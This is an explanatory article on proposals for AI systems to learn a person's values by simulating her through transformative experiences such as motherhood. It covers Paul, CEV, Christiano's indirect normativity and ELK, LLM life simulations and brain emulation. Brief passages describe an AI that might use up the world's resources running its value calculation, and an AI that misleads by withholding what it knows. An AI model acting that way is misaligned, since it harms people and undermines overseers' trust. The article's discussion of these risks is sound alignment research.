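# Simulating People Living Through Experiences as a Way to Learn Their Values

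## What does it mean to learn a person's values by simulating experiences?

Learning values by simulating experiences is a proposed way for an AI to find out what someone would care about after living through something new. The AI would build a model of the person, use it to simulate them going through the experience, and examine what the simulated person values at the end. The proposal is part of a wider effort to design AI systems that act on what people want, including things they do not want yet. Typical cases are parenthood, war, religious faith and long devotion to a vocation, because these often change what people care about.

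Ana is 32 and cannot decide whether to have a child. An AI system helps her plan her money, her career and where she lives. To do this well, it has to estimate her post-experience values, meaning what she would value once she had lived through an experience. For example, it has to estimate whether she would still want the promotion she is working toward if she became a mother, and whether she would be glad of her choice at 40. Her present opinions are weak evidence, partly because she is unsure and partly because motherhood might change them. The AI has to make the same estimates for a life without children, which she has not lived through either.

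### Why Ana cannot simply imagine it

The best-known account of Ana's difficulty comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative when it teaches a person what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. The model case is the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about color but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she walks out and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like.

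An experience is personally transformative when it radically changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. A first taste of Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, is epistemically transformative but, for most people, not personally transformative. Having a first child is usually both, and Paul calls an experience that is both a "transformative experience". Some parents do not change much as people, but Paul argues that nobody can know beforehand whether she will be one of them.

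People ordinarily decide by picturing each future and weighing it. Decision theory makes this precise by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and selecting the option with the highest total. Ana could put rough numbers on many of the probabilities, but she cannot do the same for the values, because what matters most to her is what it would be like for her to be this child's mother. She does not know how that feels, so she does not know which emotions and desires it would cause in her. Even if she guessed correctly that she would feel joy, she would not know how strong it would be. Paul claims that Ana has no rational basis for even a rough estimate, so one that proved correct would still have been a guess. Staying childless on the same grounds is no more rational, since that choice also depends on a comparison with the life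 she cannot assess.

Decision theorists have rules for choosing without knowing the probabilities, but the chooser must still know how good or bad each outcome would be. One rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use it to order the steak instead of the strange seafood if she has eaten good and bad versions of both. Ana is more like someone choosing between marmalade and Vegemite who has never tasted anything like Vegemite.

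Personal transformation adds a separate problem. Even if Ana could somehow put a value on motherhood today, she might value it differently after having a child. Paul mentions in a footnote sociological evidence that people whose earlier preferences counted against having a child come to prefer it because they had one. Learning what the later Ana would value does not settle whether her earlier or later values should guide the decision.

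Philosophers dispute the argument. Sharadin (2015), replying in the same journal issue, called it mistaken. A common criticism is that a person can learn from others how good an experience is without knowing how it feels. Paul answers that a person cannot work out an experience's value from labels such as "delicious" or "joyful" without knowing how intense the feeling would be. The distinction between feeling and value matters for the AI because showing Ana in advance how motherhood would feel may not be as hard, or as easy, as learning how she would value it, and the AI only needs to do the second.

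The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes a more gradual way of acquiring such values, which she calls aspiration. A person works toward a value over time, acting on a partial grasp of a good that she expects to understand properly only later. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, applies this to parenthood. People imagine it, read about it and watch other people's children, in fits and starts, and decide somewhere along the way. If this is right, Ana's values may already be changing, and a model that started with the birth would start too late. Callard also holds that parents and teachers can help with this work but cannot do it for the learner. Similarly, an AI might tell Ana where her efforts would lead, but she would still have to make them.

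### Working out what someone would want

Value extrapolation means working out what a person would value if they changed in specified ways, such as by knowing more, thinking more or experiencing more. People do this on a small scale every day. In an example from the LessWrong entry *normative extrapolated volition*, you go to fetch a friend some orange juice and find only lemonade. You imagine what your friend would ask for if they knew there was no orange juice, and you bring the lemonade.

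An essay on the discussion site LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, traces the idea in moral philosophy back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the view that a person's good is what they would desire if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of their options. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual person to want. Both philosophers were trying to define what is good for a person. As the essay points out, an AI can use extrapolation for a more modest purpose, to learn what someone values with reasonable but imperfect accuracy. The essay also distinguishes an idealized agent, who has perfect knowledge or reasoning, from an extrapolated one, who is the actual person after particular changes. Ana after ten years of motherhood is an extrapolated Ana, and she may be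 tired, biased and wrong about many things.

The best-known proposal to build an AI around extrapolation is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should first act on what humanity would want if people had more knowledge, could think more quickly, were closer to "the people we wished we were" and had matured further in one another's company. The AI would act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

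Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B. The change is so small that most people would not notice the extrapolation. Harder questions might require years of learning, and Yudkowsky uses the word "distance" for how difficult it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. He thought that a person helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too willing to run one another's lives. Distance is a serious problem for Ana if Paul is right about transformative experience, because some of what she would value as a mother would depend on knowledge that no explanation could give her beforehand.

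The 2004 proposal already included something close to simulated experience. The first entry in its Q&A is about how to extrapolate what people would think, and whether the method is to collect the wishes of past and present humans and extend the trends. Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. In principle, the AI would approximate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into your mind, had you think for a year, and "watched to see what your opinion would be after growing up for fifty years." Growing up for fifty years involves far more than receiving facts, and could include marriage, illness, work, grief and children.

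This is a statement of aim and includes no method. The aim is also easier than that of Ana's AI. CEV looks for wishes that a great many people would share, so Yudkowsky expected that much of the fine detail about individuals might not affect the result. But a prediction that is good for a population can be useless for one member of it, and Ana's AI needs the fine detail about her, such as her feelings about her own mother or how badly she takes to losing sleep.

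Recent writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value, have some reservations about CEV. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls it a historical precursor but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem," and would start from accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which help with almost any goal. That is a sensible place to start, but Ana's AI would still have to extrapolate. Otherwise, an honest and competent assistant would have to tell her that it does not know what she would come to value.

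### Describe it, infer it, or simulate it

An AI could go about Ana's case in three different ways.

It could describe motherhood to her and let her judge. Current language models can do this vividly and in personal detail, drawing on more testimony than Ana could read in a lifetime. Paul denies that testimony is enough for that judgment, however thorough it is, and thinks that looking after nieces and nephews is too different from raising one's own child to make up for what testimony lacks. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on another subject, suggests a weakness in this approach. Participants worked with an AI to write personalized scenarios about distant policy risks, which made the risks feel closer than an expert-written story did. The AI supplied the structure and physical detail, while the participants supplied the first-person perspective and the emotion. This works when people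 already have the relevant emotions to draw on, but Ana would have to supply a mother's feelings without ever having been a mother.

The AI could also infer Ana's later values from people who have had children, without relying on what she imagines. This is the most practical of the three methods, and it may be good enough for many purposes, but it is limited when the question is about one person. If seven in ten mothers who resemble Ana in age, income and temperament say they would make the same choice again, the AI can give her a probability of 0.7, but it cannot tell whether she would be among the seven or the three. Paul also finds it strange to let such figures decide. On the mixed evidence available in 2015, parents with children at home reported somewhat lower life satisfaction on average. A woman who had always believed that a child would make her happy would then have to stay childless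 because of other people's survey answers, and if the figures were reversed, a woman who expected to be miserable would have to become a mother.

Better data would narrow the gap. Paul accepted that research might one day identify the traits that separate contented parents from unhappy ones, but suspected that this would help only to a limited extent. An AI with detailed records of millions of lives could narrow the gap much more than the surveys of 2015 could, though nobody knows what the limit is.

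The remaining way is to simulate Ana having the child. Ana would be the source person, the living person whose values the AI is trying to learn, and the model of her that goes through the experience would be the simulated person. A run is one execution of the simulation, from Ana's present state to the point where the AI reads off the values. This approach is attractive because a run starts with Ana herself, so if the model is faithful, whatever is unusual about her affects the result. Inference from other parents gives an average over people who are more or less like her.

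Paul allows for this, more or less in passing. Paul grants that if Ana had a perfect physical duplicate who had a child and then told her what values to assign, she could use ordinary decision theory. Paul sets the case aside as science fiction with no bearing on real choices, and adds in another note that the duplicate's report probably still would not teach Ana what motherhood is like. Taken literally, then, Paul's argument implies that Ana should not work out the values by imagining them, but could accept them from a sufficiently good copy. No such copies exist. A simulation is an attempt to supply one, and whether Ana could rely on it depends on how far it falls short of perfect.

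Some existing systems resemble this method but cannot show how a person would respond to an experience. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 young Americans who were facing a decision such as whether to go to graduate school. Most of them talked for at least seven minutes with an animated, voice-cloned version of themselves, thirty years older, that had supposedly taken one of the options. A language model had written the older self's memories from a questionnaire about the participant's life and hopes. By design, those memories showed how each path could turn out well, and the researchers describe the avatars as simulations, not prophecies. The conversations did shift some people's decisions. But a system designed to produce a happy ending cannot show whether Ana would regret having a child or regret not having one. It only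 describes a possible future to her in her own voice. A run is informative only if its ending depends on what Ana is like.

Several questions would need answers before anyone could rely on such a run. How would the AI build the model, and at what point in the simulated life should it stop and ask? How much of Ana would it have to copy, and how much of the world around her, including a partner and a child? If the copy were good enough to love that child, would it be a person, and if so, would it be wrong to create her just to get an answer? Would she have to believe that her life was real? One run might end with Ana content as a mother and another with her wishing she had stayed free, and the AI would have to decide how to use both results. Hearing about either might change what the real Ana wants. And since she will only live one of these lives, how could anyone check whether the simulation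 had represented her accurately?

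## How would the procedure work, step by step?

There is no standard version of the procedure, but the proposals have enough in common to describe one in five steps:

1. Build a model of the source person from data about her.
2. Choose the experience and the world in which it happens.
3. Run the model forward in time.
4. Read off what the simulated person values at the end.
5. Decide how much weight those values get when acting for the source person now.

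The first four steps fit into one expression, *v*(*T*(*M*, *E*, *W*, *s*)). *M* is the model of the source person, *E* is the experience, and *W* is the surrounding world. *T* is the rule that governs how all of these change over time, and *v* is the method for determining the person's values at the end. The random seed *s* is a number that sets every chance event in a run, such as whether the baby sleeps. Two runs with the same *M*, *E*, *W* and *s* end identically. Since the AI cannot know which seed matches real life, it repeats the run with many seeds to get a distribution of answers.

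### Taking Ana through the steps

Ana's AI could build *M* from her messages, medical history, old diaries and some long interviews. It has to fill in whatever these leave out, and the easiest way is to assume that Ana is typical of women like her. If it does this much of the time, *M* becomes an average of other people, which a simulation ought to improve on.

*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LifeMem, which modeled 100 real people using fifteen rounds of a British survey that questions the same respondents each time. For each person, LifeMem keeps a dated record of life events and trains a small add-on to a shared language model, updating the add-on after every round. To answer a new question as that person, it also looks up the five most relevant events, discounting older ones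 so that an event from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as a new one. With LifeMem, the simulated group's answers changed between rounds more like the real group's than when the language model had only a demographic profile. The gain was modest. On one of the three language models tested, a mismatch score, where zero is perfect, fell from 0.39 to 0.33. Because the score compares groups, errors about individuals could cancel out. LifeMem also learned only from events that had already happened to the person, an advantage that Ana's AI lacks.

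The second step is hard because "having a child" covers many different experiences. The AI has to specify when the child is born, whether the partner stays, whether the child is healthy, and what the job market is like. It can choose these details deliberately or draw them at random according to how likely they are. Poonsiriwong and colleagues left out bad outcomes because, according to Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, imagining negative futures can increase distress. That was considerate to the volunteers. Ana's AI needs to simulate bad futures too, but it does not have to show them to her.

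The AI also has to simulate lives without a child, and it should reuse the same random seeds for them. If a recession hits in the seventh run with a child, it should hit in the seventh run without one. Otherwise the AI could mistake the effects of bad luck for the effects of motherhood.

For *T*, the simplest design is a yearly loop like the one in *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025). Each year, the simulation randomly draws a life event, such as a layoff or a major illness, with odds that depend on the simulated person's traits and background. A language model receives a description of the person, the event and relevant research findings, and writes how the person responds. A second model turns that response into numbers, which update the person's state for the next year. Running the loop eight times would take Ana from age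 32 to 40.

Such a loop is easy to build, but the changes it produces may not resemble those of real people. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models each play 100 invented people. Each invented person completed a personality questionnaire before and after reflecting on a life event such as childbirth, divorce or retirement. Research on real people predicts a direction of change for 27 combinations of event and trait. Taken together, the models matched the predicted direction for 14, about as many as would be expected by chance. After childbirth, for example, the invented people became less extraverted, as predicted, but also more conscientious, when the research predicts the opposite. Their changes were also too uniform, with a quarter to a third of the variation found in humans. This uniformity is the worse problem for Ana, because she may not react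 as others do. The study measured personality, not values. It also ran the models without their reasoning modes, so a better *T* may already be possible.

For *v*, the AI could ask the simulated Ana whether she would make the same choice again, or watch whether she takes the promotion. These readings can disagree. When Wang, Wang and colleagues compared changes on the questionnaire with changes in what the invented people chose in ten everyday dilemmas, the correlations were close to zero, ranging from 0.003 to 0.105. The readings also depend on timing. Three weeks after the birth, the simulated Ana might want little except sleep. No proposal has a principled rule for when to stop, but the AI could take readings at several ages and see whether they stabilize.

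Suppose the AI simulates 200 lives with a child, and in 124 of them, or 62%, Ana at 40 would choose the same again. The uncertainty from chance alone is about seven percentage points either way, and more runs would shrink it. But every run uses the same *M*, *T* and *v*. If the model gives Ana more patience than she has, all 200 lives are wrong in the same direction, and more runs would not correct that error.

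Even if the 62% estimate is exactly right, it doesn't determine what the AI should do, because it leaves open whether Ana's present or later values should guide the choice. The AI could tell her the result, or it could let her possible later selves bargain over the decision, as in a parliament. The notation doesn't specify how to decide this, which is why the fifth step is not part of it.

### CEV: predict what is predictable

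Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for the process that leads from knowledge of a person to their extrapolated wishes, and he describes its workings only as "something complicated". That knowledge could be a complete readout of the person's brain state or an approximate model of their mind, as detailed as the extrapolation needs. He leaves open how an AI would avoid creating conscious people in the process.

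The other terms also differ from Ana's case. In CEV, *T* improves the simulated people as well as letting time pass, so the simulated Ana would end up wiser than the real Ana is likely to be at 40. *W* has to include other people, because Yudkowsky did not want to learn what someone would become if they made all their decisions alone "in a padded cell". But the AI may leave out social influences that people would not want shaping the result.

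Yudkowsky thought that social life is probably impossible to predict in detail, and that a single mind is no easier, so the AI would look for general features of the outcome that it could predict. It would also measure how unpredictable the rest was. He called this unpredictability spread. The AI might be unable to predict which city Ana would live in as a mother and still be sure that she would want her child to be safe. Where the extrapolation was too chaotic, it would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

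He also partly answered the question of weight by proposing that distant and unpredictable versions of a person should have more power to stop something than to start it. By that rule, if nearly every simulated Ana regretted leaving her profession, Ana's AI would have good reason to help her keep the option of returning to it. It would need much stronger evidence to push her toward having a child.

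### Defining values by a simulation that nobody runs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to make the idea exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would work out what is good, without listing the good things. *Indirect decision theory*, an entry on Arbital, a site about AI alignment and mathematics, gives a compact version. It defines the value of a possible world *w*, written *U*(*w*), as how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealized process of reflection. The AI then takes the action with the highest expected *U*.

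In the 2012 version, *M* is an emulation of one particular human brain, defined by searching for a mathematical model that explains recordings of that brain. *W* is a simulated setting that contains a computer with unlimited power. The person can take as long as they like to study, bring in other emulated people, and even simulate whole worlds, rather than going through a single experience *E*. At the end, they produce an output that determines what the AI should maximize.

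No real computer could run this program, but the AI does not have to run it to draw conclusions about its output. For comparison, 7 to the millionth power has more than 800,000 digits, but anyone can find the last one without calculating the whole number. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and a million is divisible by four, so the last digit is 1. Without simulating centuries of thought, the AI might likewise conclude that a reasonable person with centuries to think would not decide in favor of torturing everyone. Christiano hoped that if people can reason about the process this way, an AI as intelligent as they are can too.

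A reader on LessWrong challenged this hope by imagining a definition that replaces the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition also includes an instruction to search through all possible recordings until one matches the code. In principle it still picks out the same person and the same values, but the AI can no longer use it to work out anything about them. Christiano's original essay had a fallback for an AI that could not do the reasoning itself, which was to rely on people's existing understanding of one another, if necessary by asking them. The reader doubted that the AI would know what to ask.

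Others worried that the AI might try to run the program after all and use up the world's resources on the calculation, since it would have no human values to restrain it until it had some idea of the answer. Christiano thought the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it was an adequate solution.

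"What Ana would value after eight years as a mother" is a clear enough definition even if nobody ever simulates those years, but it helps her AI only if the AI can predict the answer. Reasoning without running the simulation works best where nearly everyone would agree. It is much less likely to work for the promotion, where the answer depends on details about Ana.

### What could go wrong inside

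Many objections concerned the person in the simulation. One LessWrong reader compared them to a kidnapping victim forced to spend the rest of their life in a box answering a moral question. After ten years such a person might be mentally ill, or might give a wrong answer out of spite. Entertainment could distract them or change their values, and a promise to end the simulation once they answered could make them think mostly about their own death. Christiano replied that the person would have the means to build a very pleasant environment and a community to work with. He accepted that their values might change in other ways, for instance once they realized their situation was hypothetical.

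The reader then pointed out that this freedom creates its own problem. Early choices in designing a world from scratch shape all the later ones, and the work itself might change the person's character as much as an untested drug. Two runs that began almost identically could end with very different values. The person might also invent an attractive companion and never work on the question. The reader conceded that the result might still be good enough.

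Another commenter raised value drift, here meaning a change in values caused by the conditions of the simulation rather than by what it is meant to study. The commenter thought it would be far too hard for the first emulated person to keep their own values steady while creating and governing a whole society. In Ana's simulation, her values should change if motherhood would change them, so her AI cannot prevent all change and has to separate the effects of motherhood from the effects of being simulated.

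Current systems already show drift of the second kind. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people who talked with one another. Many of the characters began balanced between valuing security and valuing self-expression, but after repeated conversations evaluators often rated them closer to the security end, even though real populations contain many people in the middle. If Ana's AI used such a model, her simulated self might become more cautious with every conversation, and the AI could wrongly attribute the change to the child.

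A control run can detect some of this. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave their questionnaire twice and found average changes of 0.025 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale when no event came in between, compared with 0.1 to 0.24 when one did. For Ana, the AI could simulate a few uneventful months and check that she has barely changed. This check is harder over ten years, because real people change in that time anyway.

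The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made a more basic objection. People can already describe ways the process would fail, such as social pressures inside the simulation that leave everyone with twisted values. If they would call that result a failure, they are judging it by some other standard, so the result cannot define their values. One reply was that the simulated people could also foresee such failures and isolate parts of the process to inspect them from outside. Armstrong answered that they might notice too late, after they had altered themselves. He wanted many people to look for flaws before anyone built the system.

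Armstrong's argument is strong against using a simulation to define values, but weaker against using one only as evidence about them. If Ana's AI knows one way the simulation can go wrong, it can allow for that error, as a doctor allows for a test's occasional false positives, provided it has some other way to tell when the error has occurred.

### Asking people who live in the real world

Christiano later moved away from the 2012 version, mainly because an AI might become powerful without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. He also worried that hypothetical people in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from those real people would reach.

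The replacement appeared in 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. It is mainly about how to get an AI to tell people what it knows when they cannot check the answer themselves. An appendix assumes this problem is solved and uses the solution to define a goal. The definition depends on people who live in the real world under an AI's protection, and it moves forward one day at a time.

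Ana first asks the AI about the people she might be tomorrow, such as one who had dinner and one who missed it, and picks the one she would most trust to decide for her. The AI then predicts whom that Ana would pick for the day after, and repeats this along a very long chain. At any point, an Ana can instead choose someone else she considers wiser. Finally, the AI chooses what to do today by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like the result. The AI must report honestly what it knows, because a predicted video of a healthy, smiling Ana would mislead her if the AI knew that the woman in it was an impostor and didn't say so.

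Small mistakes could build up along the chain. The ELK report accepts this risk because people already face it in ordinary life, where what they do each day shapes who they will be the next. Manipulation could also go unnoticed. The report gives the example of a man who watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant manipulator and five years later wants to devote his life to making paperclips. He cannot see what went wrong, but the AI can compare him with versions of himself who saw other advertisements. If almost all of them think making paperclips is a poor use of a life, his view is suspect.

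The authors noticed that this test can backfire. If people stay sane only in air much like Earth's, most of the atmospheres an AI might consider would slowly drive them mad, and the test would treat madness as the normal result. They suggest giving more weight to conditions like those humans have adapted to. A similar problem arises with transformative experience. The test may not distinguish a woman who finds a vocation in only one of a hundred possible lives from the man with the paperclips, although she has learned something she had no chance to learn in the other ninety-nine.

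The 2021 version relies much less on the AI's predictions. The AI does not have to know in detail what people will want far in the future, as long as it keeps them safe and gathers resources for them to use once they have worked that out. This is less help to Ana, who cannot indefinitely put off deciding whether to have a child.

Her case also resembles a problem Christiano left unsolved when he discussed the proposal. People later in the chain may realize that an earlier step was a mistake but be unwilling to report it, because the AI would then steer toward a different past in which they do not exist. A mother might think her younger self chose badly and still refuse to give any answer that counted against her child's existence.

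### What people have built so far

Nobody appears to have built the whole procedure by late 2026, but most of its parts exist in working versions. LifeMem models real individuals but only follows events that they have already reported. The yearly loop generates new events and runs for decades, but its simulated people have no real counterparts to check them against. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worked with real people facing real choices, but a language model wrote each future all at once, as a set of memories. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) predicts how major events will change values, but for whole social groups rather than individuals.

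Combining these parts would be a fairly ordinary engineering project, but making the result accurate about one person would be harder. Some researchers in the field would not want an AI to take over this work even if it could. In the online discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, someone replying on ARC's behalf wrote that its research was no substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect and develop. They would be happy if AI gave people the time and safety to do that themselves, and said that every proposal they had seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation seemed "really bad".

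## How much of a person and their world would have to be simulated?

The yearly loop in the previous section represents a person with a short description and a few numbers. At the other extreme, an AI could try to copy Ana's brain cell by cell. How much detail it needs depends on the fidelity required, meaning how closely the simulation must match Ana in the respects that determine her later values. A simulation could get her taste in music wrong and still have high fidelity in this sense.

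### Answers, psychology and brains

A statistical model of answers takes the least computation. It uses facts about Ana to predict how she would answer a question, without representing what happens in her mind. A psychological model adds beliefs, emotions, habits and rules for how they affect one another. The simulated Ana might lose sleep, become short-tempered, quarrel with her partner and decide that she cannot rely on him, and her view of the promotion might change as a result. The most detailed option is whole brain emulation, which reproduces the causal workings of her particular brain closely enough to behave as it would.

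Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains too little information to determine what its writer's brain is like, so the model does well in situations like those in the diary and tends to fail in new ones. This is a serious problem for Ana's AI, because motherhood is new to her. The AI can fill the gap with other mothers' diaries, but then it again assumes that Ana is like them.

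*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap based on a workshop in Oxford, gives the standard list of levels of detail for simulating a brain. The eleven levels range from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. For most of them, the roadmap estimates how much computing power a human brain would need and gives a range of years for when $1 million would buy it. The earlier year assumes that prices keep falling as fast as they had for supercomputers, and the later year assumes the slower trend for ordinary computers.

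| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Calculations per second | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Single neurons and when they fire | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also the electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part | 1 million | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
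| 10 | Single molecules | 310 trillion | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected a level between 4 and 6 to be enough. One of them, John Fiala, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual would take at least level 4, and that a full account of how neurons compute would probably take level 6 or finer.

Every such guess relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser behaves without following each atom, because small-scale events affect large-scale ones only in a simple, regular way. They cannot do the same for a turbulent fluid, where small eddies change large ones. Nobody knows at what scale the brain has such a separation. If it has none above the level of single molecules, then by the roadmap's estimates nobody will be able to emulate Ana this century.

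The roadmap also distinguishes an emulation that behaves and learns like a human in general from one that keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. Ana's AI needs the second kind, and the emulation must also change as Ana would. Otherwise, it might pass for Ana with her closest friends on the first day of a run and still become a different mother from the one she would become.

### Changes that run through the body

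A perfect model of Ana's brain would not be enough if part of the change starts elsewhere in her body. Zanichelli and colleagues mention, for example, that proteins in a male fruit fly's seminal fluid cause the female to stop accepting males for a while after mating and to lay more eggs. Flies also prefer cooler places when hungry and warmer ones when well fed. A model that contained the whole fly brain but no body chemistry would get these preferences wrong.

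In humans, the best-studied case is pregnancy. Hoekzema and colleagues (2017), in *Pregnancy leads to long-lasting changes in human brain structure*, scanned 25 women before they conceived and again after their first child was born. The women lost gray matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's cell bodies, mainly in regions used to understand other people. The pattern was so consistent that a computer could distinguish all of them from 20 women who had not been pregnant. Most of the loss remained two years later. The researchers found no such change in 19 first-time fathers.

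Pritschet and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroanatomical changes observed over the course of a human pregnancy*, followed one 38-year-old woman through 26 scans, from three weeks before conception to two years after the birth. Gray matter shrank in more than 80% of the regions they measured, by about 4% on average. Servin-Barthet and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline of nearly 5% in more than 100 pregnant women, with partial recovery in the six months after birth. Fathers' brains may change too, since Martínez-García and colleagues (2022) found small losses in 40 fathers, about twice as many fathers as in the 2017 study.

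These studies show that pregnancy physically changes the brain, but they provide much less evidence about values. The closest they come to measuring what a mother cares about is the 2017 study's finding that women with larger brain changes tended to report a stronger attachment to their babies. The researchers did not ask whether the women still wanted other things, such as a promotion at work. A correlation in 25 people also cannot show that the brain changes caused the attachment. Adoptive parents come to love their children too, so the physical changes of pregnancy cannot be the only route to that love. Ana's AI would have good reason to include hormones and lost sleep in its model, but it would have no way yet to know how much of the change in her values depends on them.

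Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that an emulation would need the brain and only some parts of the body. They thought simple models of nutrients and hormones would be enough for a realistic response to hunger, and that a mechanical model of the whole body would take about 10^14 calculations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain would need. A map of how the fly's nervous system connects to the rest of its body, published in *Nature* in June 2026, gives some reason for caution about these assumptions. It suggests that many local circuits control behavior together, with less central control than researchers had supposed, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*.

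The roadmap estimates that simulating an environment convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations per second, again far fewer than simulating the brain. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* goes further and suggests that a simulated person could manage with a virtual body and surroundings that allow little more than talking, reading and typing. That might be enough for office work, but not for motherhood, which involves holding a baby. The AI also has to get right whatever affects Ana's values, which is harder than simulating graphics and physics. This includes the child's temperament, the cost of childcare, whether her employer keeps her job open, and how the people around her behave.

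### What brain simulation can do now

The most complete results are for the fruit fly. Scientists have mapped the connectome of an adult female's brain, meaning all of its roughly 140,000 neurons and the more than 50 million connections between them. Checking the map took 33 person-years. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the map into a working model. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the connections, until stimulating the neurons that taste sugar produced the right activity in a neuron that controls the fly's feeding tube. The model then got 91% of 164 predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming.

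Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company gave a simulated fly brain a virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts contact with virtual sugar or dust into brain activity, reads a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly. The movement changes what the fly senses next. The fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats.

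The brain model does less of this than the video suggests. Separate controllers, which learned by imitating real flies, produce the walking, and the brain model directs them much as a driver uses a wheel and pedals. The program reads only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain, and what the simulated fly sees has little effect on what it does. Eon Systems says that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are also largely missing. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports 91% accuracy for the embodied fly, but that figure comes from Shiu's tests of the brain model without a body. The same article points out that the fly cannot form a memory, a limitation that matters more for Ana.

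The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS consortium published it in 2025, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. A team led by Eric Wang (2025) trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films, and it could predict how individual neurons would respond to new films. The team trained a shared core on eight mice and fitted smaller parts to each animal, which worked better than training a separate network for each mouse. Ana's AI could use the same design, with a general model of people and a smaller part fitted to her. But the mouse network doesn't predict how an experience such as raising a litter would change the mouse.

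An AI has also built a model of a single living animal. IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026), a Chinese news story, describes an experiment by the San Francisco company Exin. For three nights, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose images and sounds for one mouse, predicted its reaction, compared the prediction with the mouse's brain signals and movements, and updated the model. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night alone. Exin's chief executive said the predictions improved each night, but single reactions and new kinds of stimulus were still hard to predict. Predicting Ana's reaction to motherhood would be even harder, because her AI cannot repeatedly expose her to small samples of it and correct its model after each one.

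Researchers have simulated about as many neurons as a human brain has, but they haven't reproduced the detailed structure of a real one. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons on roughly 14,000 graphics processors. They worked from brain images too coarse to show single cells and used probabilities to decide which neurons connect. Their simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, so eight years of Ana's life would take at least 520 years. The largest piece of real human brain that anyone has mapped in fine detail is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole. People had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

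Mapping a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion to check by hand, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Costs are falling quickly. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the cost per neuron was about $16,000 in 1986 and may approach $1 by 2030. At that price, a human map would still cost around $86 billion.

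The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human brain simulation a few decades away. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think detailed emulations may not be feasible for decades, if ever, but add that AI could speed up the research. Given how much AI sped up other sciences in 2026, a forecast that assumes the old pace of research probably gives too late a date.

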